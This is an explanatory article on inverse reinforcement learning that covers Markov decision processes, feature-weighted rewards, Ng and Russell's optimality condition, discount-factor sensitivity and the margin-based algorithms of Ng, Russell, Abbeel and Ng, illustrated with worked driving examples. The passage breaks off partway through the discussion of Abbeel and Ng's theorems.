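# Inverse reinforcement learning: recovering the weights a person uses to evaluate future states

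## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The record might show when a driver on a motorway braked, when they changed lane, and how close they came to other cars. The methods search for a set of priorities under which that driving makes sense and express them as numbers, such as a positive weight for a quick journey and a negative one for a near miss.

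The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer specifies a numerical reward and a computer agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Roboticists use it to teach machines tasks that people can perform but cannot specify, and economists use a closely related method to predict how people will respond to a tax that has never been tried. The *demonstrator* is the person or agent whose behaviour is recorded (the literature often uses "expert", though the demonstrator need not be skilled), and the *observer* is the algorithm or researcher that infers the reward.

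### The parts of a decision

Most of this work describes behaviour with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a choice that someone faces repeatedly while the situation changes, partly because of their last choice. The model has five parts.

A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including the car's lane, its speed, and its distance from the nearest car. An *action* is something the driver can do in that state, such as braking or moving left. The *transition model*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ when the driver takes action a in state s. If the driver pulls out in front of a faster car, for example, the probability might be 0.95 that the other car slows down and 0.05 that they collide. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means here, so the state must include anything from the past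 that still matters. The *reward function* R(s) gives a number for how good a state is in itself. It can also depend on the action, with little change to the mathematics. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step into the future. With γ = 0.99 and one step per minute, a reward an hour away counts for a little over half as much as the same reward now.

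A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A crude policy for driving is "keep right, but move left when there is a slow car ahead."

The observer has all of this except the reward. A search through every possible reward function would be hopeless in a problem of any size, so the observer usually supposes that the reward depends on a limited number of *features*, measurable properties of a state such as the car's speed or whether it has just hit something. Each feature φᵢ has a *weight* wᵢ, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the reward or takes from it:

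R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The observer now has to infer a short list of weights. This form can express any reward if every state has its own feature. In practice, the features the observer thinks to include limit which rewards it can express.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recovered such weights in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic around it, and the driver could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded the car's position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane, with a distance of zero meaning a collision. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions above all and otherwise preferred the right lane; in the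 "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible. These are some of the weights the algorithm produced:

| Feature | Nice driver | Nasty driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −0.0767 | 0.2340 |
| Off the road, left | −0.0439 | −0.1098 |
| Left lane | 0.0077 | 0.0092 |
| Middle lane | 0.0078 | 0.0487 |
| Right lane | 0.0318 | 0.0576 |
| Off the road, right | −0.0035 | −0.0056 |

Counting only these features, the weights in the nice driver's column give a reward of 0.0318 for cruising in the right lane, 0.0318 − 0.0767 = −0.0449 for hitting a car there, and −0.0035 for swerving onto the right verge. The nice driver would therefore rather swerve than collide. For the nasty driver, the same collision has a reward of 0.2916, so that driver has no reason to swerve.

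The weights have the signs one would hope for, but Abbeel and Ng note that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves. For example, in another of their five driving styles, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight, 0.0094, although this driver was indifferent to them.

### Reward and value

Reward is how good a state is in itself. *Value* also takes in everything that the driver can expect to follow from it. For a driver who follows policy π, the value of state s is

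V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, π]

where E stands for the average over all the futures that the transition model allows, each in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a driver only wants to get home, so the only feature is minutes spent driving, with a weight of −1. At a junction they can stay on the town streets, 35 minutes from home, or join an empty motorway, 20 minutes from home. The next minute has a reward of −1 on either road. But with γ = 0.99 per minute, the value of the motorway is about −18.2 and the value of the streets is about −29.7. The driver takes the motorway because it gets them home sooner, so an observer who concluded that they like motorways would have mistaken value for reward.

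The term "evaluation function" can lead to the same mistake, since it can refer to any rule that scores states. In game programs it means an estimate of value. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it searches some moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. The simplest score is a weighted count of the pieces on each side. Teaching notes from the University of Vermont give a queen nine points, a rook five, a bishop or a knight three, and a pawn one. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and it arrives only when the game is over. Having a queen earns no reward in itself, so its nine points are an estimate of how much it tends to help a player win. Claude Shannon, who worked on one of the first chess-playing machines, wrote in 1950 that a simple and exact evaluating function for chess would probably never exist.

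Inverse reinforcement learning usually attaches its weights to the reward. The observer then computes value from those weights and the transition model, instead of estimating value directly. A weight on reward is meant to describe what a person cares about, whereas a weight on value also reflects which states lead to which others.

### Planning, copying and inferring

Planning uses a known reward and a transition model to find a good policy. Satellite navigation, for example, has a fixed reward (fewer minutes) and works out the turns. Imitation uses recordings of a good driver to train a program to do whatever the driver did in each situation. It needs no reward, no transition model, and no assumption that the driver chose well. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to find the reward. The observer can then give that reward to a planner, so this method often produces a policy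 too, but in more steps than imitation.

One reason to infer a reward from behaviour is that people cannot write it down. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver has to trade off: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Both could drive, but neither believed they could confidently assign numbers to these goals. They remark that it is easy to say in English that a driver wants "personal happiness", but a program must be given happiness as a function of the state of the road. Hand-written rewards also tend to capture one aspect of a task and miss another. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) consider a car merging into heavy traffic, with a reward that adds a point for every action that brings its speed closer to that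 of the traffic and subtracts a point for every action that does the opposite. This reward omits keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting in too close to the car behind, so the designer has to go back and tune it.

In a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) complained about engineers who tried one mathematical criterion after another until the resulting controller looked good to them. The engineers' own judgment was the real criterion, and they used the formula only to adjust the controller.

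The other practical advantage of a reward is that it can carry over to situations nobody demonstrated. A driver has the same priorities on a wet road as on a dry one but needs to brake earlier. A policy copied from dry days has the wrong braking distances for wet roads, while the old reward, combined with a transition model for wet roads, yields new ones. Arora and Doshi, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, note that even a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies.

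Some experiments support this. Abbeel and Ng set up a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks, a few of which carried a reward, and made 30% of moves go astray at random. Their algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to come close to the demonstrator's performance. A program that repeated the demonstrator's action in familiar squares and moved at random in the others needed far more. The setup gave inference an advantage, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the features the algorithm used, and the algorithm had the correct transition model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a more direct test of the claim about new situations, in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. A policy learned by imitation failed completely, while an agent trained on an inferred reward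 found a way to crawl.

Economists estimate rewards for much the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is little evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and then computed their choices under other rates. In the model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The accuracy of this forecast depends on the accuracy of the estimated preferences.

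Sometimes people want to know the reward itself. For example, a biologist who asks what a foraging animal is optimising doesn't need a robot that forages the same way.

### Where the idea came from

Control theorists were the first to work on the question. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and its constraints, looked for the criteria that would lead to it, and found them in some simple cases. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law, a fixed rule that sets a machine's controls from its current state, and looked for every criterion, or performance index, under which that law is optimal. His full answer covered only systems with linear dynamics, a single control variable and a quadratic penalty.

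Obermayer and Muckler tried this mathematics on people the following year. They took published models of how human operators track a target by hand, and computed the weights on each kind of error that would make the operators' behaviour optimal. The weights showed little consistency, and some were negative, as if the operator wanted larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler did not believe this, and suggested that the operators might be minimising something other than squared error, or responding to quantities that the models left out. They generally had one subject per condition, so they could not tell, and they called the data inconclusive. Even so, their results illustrate how a false assumption about the demonstrator can produce weights that look like a strange preference.

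The classic example in economics is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. In the economist Fedor Iskhakov's account of the model, each bus came in once a month and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and a new engine. A new engine costs a lot today but saves trouble later, so his choices at different mileages are evidence of how he weighed the immediate cost against the later benefit. Economists built a field on this approach, and its models are mathematically almost the same as those in a leading branch of inverse reinforcement learning.

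In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page paper for a conference on learning theory, partly with a view to modelling human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) presented three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two require knowing the demonstrator's entire policy, and the third is for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell also derived the condition that a reward must meet for a given policy to be optimal. Many rewards meet it, including the one that is zero everywhere.

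### What the classic method assumes

- The observer knows which features matter to the demonstrator.
- The reward is a weighted sum of those features.
- The observer knows the transition model, and the demonstrator acts on the same one.
- The demonstrator chooses the best action available, or something close to it.
- The demonstrator's preferences stay the same for as long as the observer watches.

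## How looking ahead turns a choice into evidence about weights

A driver has two ways to get to work. The motorway has one turn and takes 15 minutes, or 40 if there is a jam, which happens with probability 0.2. The back road has four turns and always takes 17 minutes. The driver has to choose before knowing whether there is a jam, and takes the motorway. An observer who has all these figures wants to know how much the driver dislikes a turn compared with a minute of driving.

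The observer starts with what each road offers on average. The motorway takes 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 minutes, with one turn. Written as (minutes, turns), the totals are (20, 1) for the motorway and (17, 4) for the back road, so the driver accepted three extra minutes to avoid three turns. Suppose that a minute costs 1 and a turn costs c, which makes the weights −1 and −c. The motorway is at least as good as the back road only if

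−20 − c ≥ −17 − 4c, which means c ≥ 1.

This driver therefore dislikes a turn at least as much as an extra minute of travel, and possibly far more, since a driver with c = 50 would also have taken the motorway.

An observer who ignores the possible jam compares (15, 1) with (17, 4). The motorway now wins on both features, so anyone who dislikes minutes and turns would take it. The choice rules out only a driver who enjoys turns, and enjoys each one more than two-thirds as much as they dislike a minute. The driver did the same thing in both cases, and on most days there was no jam to see. The choice was informative because of something that probably didn't happen. (All this supposes that the driver knows about the jams too.)

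A second choice can set an upper limit on c. Suppose roadworks raise the probability of a jam to 0.4, so that the motorway takes 25 minutes on average, and the driver switches to the back road. The driver accepted three more turns to save eight minutes, so c is at most 8/3, or about 2.7. Together the two choices put c between 1 and 2.7. The driver's choice on a day with a jam probability of 0.3 would cut that range roughly in half, whichever road they took.

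### Expected feature totals

The same reasoning works for any policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Abbeel and Ng rewrite the policy's value in two steps:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) | π] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | π] = w·μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step and in every future, so we can move them outside the average. The average that remains is μ(π), the *expected feature totals*, which lists the discounted amount of each feature that policy π collects on average. In the motorway example, γ is 1, which causes no problem because the trip soon ends, and μ is (20, 1) or (17, 4).

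This separates the look-ahead from the preferences. The transition model, the policy and the discount factor determine μ, and the weights are applied only afterwards. To score an action, the observer uses the transition model to predict the sequences of states that might follow it, assuming the demonstrator acts on their policy from then on. The observer adds up the features along each sequence, discounting later states, and averages the sums by probability. Multiplying this average by the weights gives the action's value.

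If the demonstrator chose the best action, its total must score at least as well as that of any alternative:

w·(μ_chosen − μ_other) ≥ 0

Each possible pair of weights can be plotted as a point, with the weight on minutes along one axis and the weight on turns along the other. The pairs that make the two roads equally good lie on a straight line through the origin. Here the difference in totals is (3, −3), so this is the line on which the two weights are equal. Choosing the motorway rules out every pair on one side of the line. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more it is the higher-dimensional equivalent. Each further choice adds another boundary through the origin, and the remaining weights form a wedge. Because every boundary passes through the origin, doubling all the weights never moves a point across one, which is why the example had to fix the size of the weight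 on minutes at 1.

With this formula, the observer can't learn from a choice about preferences that the features don't capture. A road that took exactly 20 minutes every day, with one turn, would have the same totals as the motorway, so the two would tie under any weights on minutes and turns. A driver who hates unpredictable journeys would much prefer the reliable road, but the observer could represent this preference only by adding a feature, such as arriving late.

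In practice the observer has recordings of the demonstrator but not their policy, so Abbeel and Ng add up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and average the results. They stop after H = log_γ(ε(1 − γ)) steps, which changes the value by at most ε if every reward is between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is 917.

### Ng and Russell's condition

The driver on the way to work made one choice between two roads, but in a full Markov decision process the demonstrator chooses in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell derived a condition that covers all these choices at once when there are finitely many states and the observer knows the whole policy.

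The condition needs some notation. Call the action that the demonstrator takes a₁ in every state. This is only relabelling, so a₁ can mean braking in one state and moving left in another. For each action a, the matrix P_a holds the transition model, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. R is the list of rewards, one per state, and I is the identity matrix. The demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

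(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0

in every row. The condition is necessary and sufficient, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress. Every reward that meets it makes the policy optimal, and no other reward does.

It follows from Bellman's equation, according to which the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. For a demonstrator who always takes a₁,

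V = R + γP_a1 V, so (I − γP_a1)V = R, and V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R.

The policy is optimal if no other action would have been better in any state:

R + γP_a1 V ≥ R + γP_a V

The demonstrator gets the present state's reward under either action, so R cancels. Dividing by γ leaves P_a1 V ≥ P_a V, where the short proof in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ends. Replacing V with the expression above gives Ng and Russell's condition. The condition covers only single departures, in which the demonstrator takes a once and then returns to a₁. That is enough, because if no single departure improves on a policy, no plan with more departures does either.

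The formula is easiest to read from right to left. R is how good each state is in itself. The inverse matrix does the looking ahead. Komanduru and Honorio expand it as

(I − γP_a1)^(-1) = I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …

where the successive terms give the probability of being in each state now, after one step, after two steps, and so on, with the usual discounting. The entry in row i and column j is therefore the discounted number of visits to state j that a demonstrator starting in state i can expect. Multiplying these visits by R gives value. The first factor, P_a1 − P_a, is how much more likely each next state becomes when the demonstrator takes a₁ instead of a. The whole product is how much better the future looks after the chosen action.

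For example, take a two-lane road with one state for each lane, γ = 0.9, and a driver who always chooses the right lane. Starting in the right lane, the driver expects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted visits to it and none to the left lane. Starting in the left lane, the driver expects one discounted visit to it and nine to the right lane. Starting in the right lane therefore gives one more visit to the right lane and one fewer to the left, so the condition becomes R(right) − R(left) ≥ 0, which means the driver likes the right lane at least as much as the left. This result is obvious with two states, but the same calculation works when the consequences of a choice spread over hundreds of states.

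When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the inverse matrix gives the expected feature totals from each state, and each row of the condition becomes another inequality of the form w·(μ_chosen − μ_other) ≥ 0. Each state has one inequality for every action not taken, so a problem with 100 states and four actions yields 300 flat boundaries, though many may coincide. The condition determines which rewards are allowed, but choosing one requires another rule, such as preferring rewards under which the demonstrator's actions have much higher expected value than the alternatives.

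### How far ahead the demonstrator looks

γ appears in both μ and Ng and Russell's condition, and the observer usually has to assume a value for it. The assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose a van owner spends an hour servicing the van now and avoids a three-hour repair in a year. With a monthly discount factor of γ, the service was worth it if the owner dislikes an hour of repair at least 1/(3γ¹²) times as much as an hour of servicing.

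| Discount factor per month | Least cost of an hour of repair, relative to an hour of servicing |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1,365 |

If γ is 0.99, the owner might mind repairs less than servicing. If it is 0.5, the owner must dislike repairs strongly. If it is 0, no dislike of repairs could explain the servicing, so the observer would have to conclude that the owner enjoys servicing vans.

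Someone with a discount factor close to 1 plans far ahead, while someone with a small one cares mostly about what happens soon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care units, which differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. Units that do this faster put more weight on immediate changes in the patient's state, which corresponds to a smaller discount factor. Two units could therefore want the same things for their patients and still act differently because their discount factors differ.

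Most methods fix the discount factor γ in advance from knowledge of the field. Leaving it open enlarges the set of rewards that fit the observed behavior. Several demonstrators can help if they share a reward but look ahead by different amounts, because the same reward must then fit all their behavior. Yao and colleagues found in their experiments that, with more than two demonstrators, only a small set of discount factors was compatible with any shared reward. The observer may then be able to infer both the reward and the discount factors.

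Even a slight error in the discount factor γ can be serious in principle. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. They proved that if actions have some effect on what happens next, and the observer's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the error in the inferred reward is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5.

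Suppose a driver gets a reward of 990 for pulling into a lay-by and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it a minute later. At a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, the penalty is worth exactly 990 at the moment of pulling in, so the lay-by has no effect on the driver's plans. At 0.98 the penalty is worth only 980. Every visit then has a net value of 10, and a driver with otherwise ordinary priorities would stop at every lay-by on the road. Scaling up the reward and penalty together would make this net value as large as one likes. So two reward functions that lead to identical behaviour at one discount factor can lead to very different behaviour at another, however close the two factors are.

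This worst case depends on the observer considering every possible reward. Skalse and Abate suggest that a restricted set of rewards might avoid the problem. For instance, an observer whose only features are minutes and turns could never infer the strange reward for lay-bys. In the van example, an observer with two sensible features can still go wrong, but its error grows gradually with the error in γ. Skalse and Abate note that economists' and psychologists' estimates of how fast people discount the future cover a fairly large range.

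If the observer only wants to predict behaviour, assuming a discount factor lower than the demonstrator's can help. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in four kinds of simulated grid, where the demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99. They gave two standard algorithms varying amounts of data and counted the states in which the inferred policy chose a different action from the demonstrator's. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data.

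Their explanation is overfitting. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the optimal policy depends only on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. As γ rises, later rewards can outweigh immediate ones, and more policies could be optimal. An observer with few recordings can then choose a policy that matches them but is wrong everywhere else. Xu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the loss that has two parts. The first comes from limited data, and it grows with the observer's γ and shrinks with more recordings. The second comes from planning less far ahead than the demonstrator, and it disappears when the two discount factors are equal. An intermediate γ best balances the two, and the observer can find it by holding back some recordings and checking which γ predicts them best.

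But their experiments measured wrong actions, not errors in the reward. A reward fitted with too low a γ has to make up for the missing look-ahead, which is why the van owner seemed to enjoy servicing. Such a reward may predict the next service well, but it comes closer to describing value than to describing what the owner cares about.

### Solving the problem again for every trial

Neither road to work offered further choices. Now suppose the motorway has an exit. A driver who meets a jam can leave there and arrive after 35 minutes and four turns in total, instead of 40 minutes and one turn. Leaving saves five minutes but adds three turns, so it is worthwhile if c is below 5/3.

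This complicates the observer's task. To test c = 1, the observer has to assume that the driver would leave the motorway in a jam, which gives expected totals of (19, 1.6). To test c = 2, the observer has to assume that the driver would stay, which gives (20, 1) as before. The totals now depend on the very weight that the observer is trying to find. (Working through both cases, the choice of the motorway now shows only that c is at least 0.83.)

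Ng and Russell's condition avoids this difficulty because the observer already knows what the demonstrator does in every state, and can calculate the inverse matrix once. Recordings cover only some states, so most algorithms use two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a set of weights. The inner loop solves the whole forward problem for those weights, finding the policy that a demonstrator with those weights would follow and the feature totals it would collect. The outer loop then compares the result with the recordings, adjusts the weights, and repeats the process. Rust's method for the bus engines, which economists call the nested fixed point algorithm, has the same structure.

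One way to solve the inner problem is to guess the value of every state and then repeatedly improve all the guesses with Bellman's equation. According to Rawat and Rust, each sweep through the states takes a number of operations proportional to |A||S|², the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by γ, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* for demonstrators who choose partly at random. Looking further ahead therefore takes more computation, since cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 can take 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999. Another method, policy iteration, needs only a few rounds, but each takes a number of operations proportional to |S|³.

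The number of states also grows quickly as measurements are added. If the state consists of a car's position, its speed and the distance to the car in front, and each can take ten values, there are 1,000 states. Adding the same three measurements for a second car makes a million. With five actions, a sweep then takes about 5 trillion operations instead of 5 million, and the observer needs many sweeps for every trial set of weights. Richard Bellman, who developed this kind of planning, called the problem the curse of dimensionality. Some problems have a structure that greatly reduces the computation. On a map, for example, each stretch of road leads directly to only a few others, so almost all the transition probabilities are zero.

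Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used that structure to infer route preferences from about 110 million trips on a network of 200 million states. They divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward for each, and merged consecutive stretches of road where a driver has no choice of route. Training the final model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

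Barnes and colleagues also saved time by limiting the full look-ahead, which considers all the routes a driver might take, to the next few stretches of road. Beyond that, their algorithm assumes that the driver follows the single best route to the destination. In their tests, ten steps of full look-ahead gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than a standard method that used it all the way. They suspect that people may plan in a similar way, weighing up the alternatives nearby and approximating the rest. Their evidence is indirect, since it comes from which algorithm predicted routes best.

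Economists have a different shortcut, which Rawat and Rust credit to Hotz and Miller. The observer first estimates from the data how often people choose each action in each state, and treats those frequencies as the policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer can then calculate the expected feature totals of each action just once, assuming that people keep behaving as they did in the data. This requires solving one system of equations for each feature, plus one for the randomness in people's choices. After that, trying a new set of weights takes little more than multiplication. But errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the weights.

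Researchers are still looking for ways around the inner loop. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two alternatives to running it from scratch each time. One is to update the weights and the policy together, and the other is to calculate how the solution would shift if the weights changed slightly. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) removes the loop for continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. It assumes that better actions are more likely, and specifically that the logarithm of an action's probability equals the action's value minus a term that is the same for every action in that state. The log-probability and the value must then change at the same rate as the angle changes. The algorithm learns that rate from the demonstrations, uses it to recover the values,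 and then recovers the reward from the values.

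## Choosing weights that put the demonstrator ahead by a margin

Many rewards usually satisfy Ng and Russell's condition. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they suggested choosing the reward that maximizes the *margin*, the amount by which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives.

Choosing weights that give a wide margin rules out useless answers such as a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good. But this is only a rule for choosing among rewards that fit the behavior. A driver who slightly prefers the right lane and always takes the best action will keep right as consistently as one who strongly dislikes the other lanes, so a wide-margin method will infer the strong dislike for both.

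### Ng and Russell's linear programme

When the observer knows the whole policy, the first of Ng and Russell's algorithms maximises

Σₛ minₐ (P_a1(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

where P_a(s) is the row of the matrix P_a for state s. In each state, the first part compares the demonstrator's action with its closest rival, and measures how much more value the demonstrator can expect in the next state. It then adds up these margins over all states. The second part is a penalty on large rewards, and λ sets how much it counts.

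The reward must also meet Ng and Russell's condition, and every state's reward must lie between −R_max and R_max. Without these bounds, the observer could double every margin by doubling every reward, and there would be no best answer. After a standard trick removes the minimum and the absolute values, the problem is a linear programme, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum under limits that are also weighted sums, and ordinary software can solve it quickly.

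The penalty is there because Ng and Russell preferred simple rewards. Suppose a driver on a three-lane road can steer into any lane in one step and always chooses the right lane. In every state, the margin is the reward for the right lane minus the reward for the better of the other two. With R_max = 1, the programme gives these rewards:

| λ | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
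| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the right lane's reward from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the margin in each of three states and λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile when λ is below 3. Lowering both of the other lanes to −1 also adds 3 to the total margin but adds 2λ to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only when λ is below 1.5. When λ is above 3, the penalty exceeds any gain in margin, so the best rewards are all zero.

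Ng and Russell recommended a λ just below the point at which the whole reward becomes zero, since this gives the simplest reward that still explains something. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive a formula for that point in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, but suggest finding it by trial and error in practice. The driver in the table behaves the same way whatever λ is, but the observer's choice of λ determines whether the observer reports a driver who only likes the right lane or one who also dislikes the other two.

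Ng and Russell tested the programme on a 5-by-5 grid where 30% of moves went in a random direction and only one square had a reward. Figures in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* show that the inferred reward became simpler as they raised λ. The penalty suited this problem because no nonzero reward is simpler than a single rewarded square.

Zhu and colleagues measured the results of a similar test on a 16 by 16 grid with 10% random moves. The inferred reward scored 0.85 on a scale where an unrelated reward scores about 0 and a reward that differs from the true one only in size scores 1. The best policy under the inferred reward matched the demonstrator's action in 94% of squares. The constraints guarantee that the demonstrator's action is among the best in every square, so the other 6% are presumably ties. The calculation took 1.65 seconds.

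In the mountain-car task, a car in a valley has too weak an engine to drive straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to gather speed. This task is harder because its states are continuous, so the observer cannot list every position and speed. Ng and Russell's second algorithm instead writes the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions and checks the condition at a finite sample of states. There may be no such sum, other than zero, that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal, so the algorithm allows the demonstrator's action to have a lower value than an alternative, but counts each shortfall double. Arthur Fischer's seminar paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes the resulting reward as very close to the true one, but gives no measure of the error.

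Sometimes no useful reward fits the behaviour. One example is a driver on a two-lane road who changes lane at every step. Each change is best only if the new lane has at least as much value as the old one, so the two lanes must have equal value and therefore equal reward. With any penalty, the programme then returns zero for both. A real driver might weave for a good reason, such as passing slow cars, but a state that contains only the lane cannot represent that reason.

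Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a common result when people or animals pursue one subgoal after another. Their example is a simulated snake that chases a single rewarded square, which moves elsewhere as soon as the snake reaches it. From the same square, the snake may head left at one moment and right later, so no fixed reward explains both moves. To address this, they divide the record into stretches, one per subgoal, and infer a separate reward for each, which requires the observer to know where one subgoal ends and the next begins.

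Adding up the margins has another weakness. The programme can leave one state with a margin of zero to get a large margin in another, and a slight error in the transition model can then make the zero margin negative. Komanduru and Honorio tested this on small random problems with estimated transition models, and the programme's reward usually failed to make the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true model. Their method requires a margin of at least 1 in every state and minimises the total size of the rewards subject to that requirement. Given enough data, it succeeded almost every time.

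### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Ng and Russell's third algorithm works from recordings. It compares the demonstrator's estimated value with the values of a growing list of other policies, each of which is the best policy under an earlier guess at the reward. Abbeel and Ng turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Average the recordings to estimate the demonstrator's expected feature totals, μ_E.
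2. Pick any policy and calculate its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, t.
4. If t is no more than a small number ε, chosen in advance, stop.
5. Otherwise find the best policy under these weights, add it to the list with its totals, and go back to step 3.

In step 3, the observer solves

t = max_w minⱼ w·(μ_E − μⱼ)

where μⱼ holds the totals of the j-th policy on the list. The squares of the weights can add up to at most 1, which again stops the observer from widening the margin by inflating the weights. This limit makes the problem a quadratic programme, and it is the same problem that a support vector machine, a standard tool for separating two groups of points, solves.

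In a small example, the driver on the way to work has three routes. The motorway takes 20 minutes on average with one turn, the back road takes 17 minutes with four turns, and a scenic detour takes 30 minutes with one turn. The driver takes the motorway, and the observer's list starts with the back road.

| Round | Weight on a minute | Weight on a turn | Margin | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
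| 1 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 4.24 | Scenic detour |
| 2 | −0.225 | −0.974 | 2.25 | Motorway |

In the first round, the observer knows only that the driver chose the motorway over the back road, which takes fewer minutes but has more turns. The weights with the widest margin therefore treat extra minutes as good, as if the driver enjoyed driving, and the best route under them is the scenic detour. Once the detour is on the list, the observer needs weights that also rank the motorway above it, so minutes now count against a route. The best route is then the motorway. Its totals equal the driver's, so the next margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

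Each policy is a point on a chart with minutes along one axis and turns along the other. A set of weights is a direction, and a policy's score is how far its point lies in that direction. The observer looks for the direction in which the demonstrator's point is furthest ahead of the known points, then uses the planner to find the policy whose point lies furthest in that direction. The observer adds each new point to the known points, and the demonstrator is then no longer ahead in the direction that produced it.

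The points between two policies represent mixtures of them. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between the back road and the detour has average totals halfway between those of the two routes. The margin t is the distance from the demonstrator's point to the nearest mixture of known policies. When t falls to ε, some mixture has nearly the same totals as the demonstrator. The designer can use that mixture by picking one of its policies at random at the start and keeping to it, or can choose a policy from the list by hand.

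Abbeel and Ng also give a *projection* version that avoids the quadratic programme. It keeps a single point, μ̄, representing the best mixture so far. When the planner returns a new policy with totals μ, the observer draws a line from μ̄ to μ and moves μ̄ to the point on that line nearest to μ_E. The new weights are μ_E − μ̄, the direction from the mixture to the demonstrator. In the example, this version finds the same ratio of weights and stops at the same route.

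*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection version is, apart from a small change, an optimisation method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. The method finds the point in a region closest to a target without mapping the region first. This is useful here because the number of deterministic policies is |A|^|S|, the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Four actions and 100 states give more than 10^60 policies, but the planner has to find only one good policy in each round.

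### What the theorems guarantee

The first of Abbeel and Ng's theorems limits the number of rounds. Both versions stop after at most

n = O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

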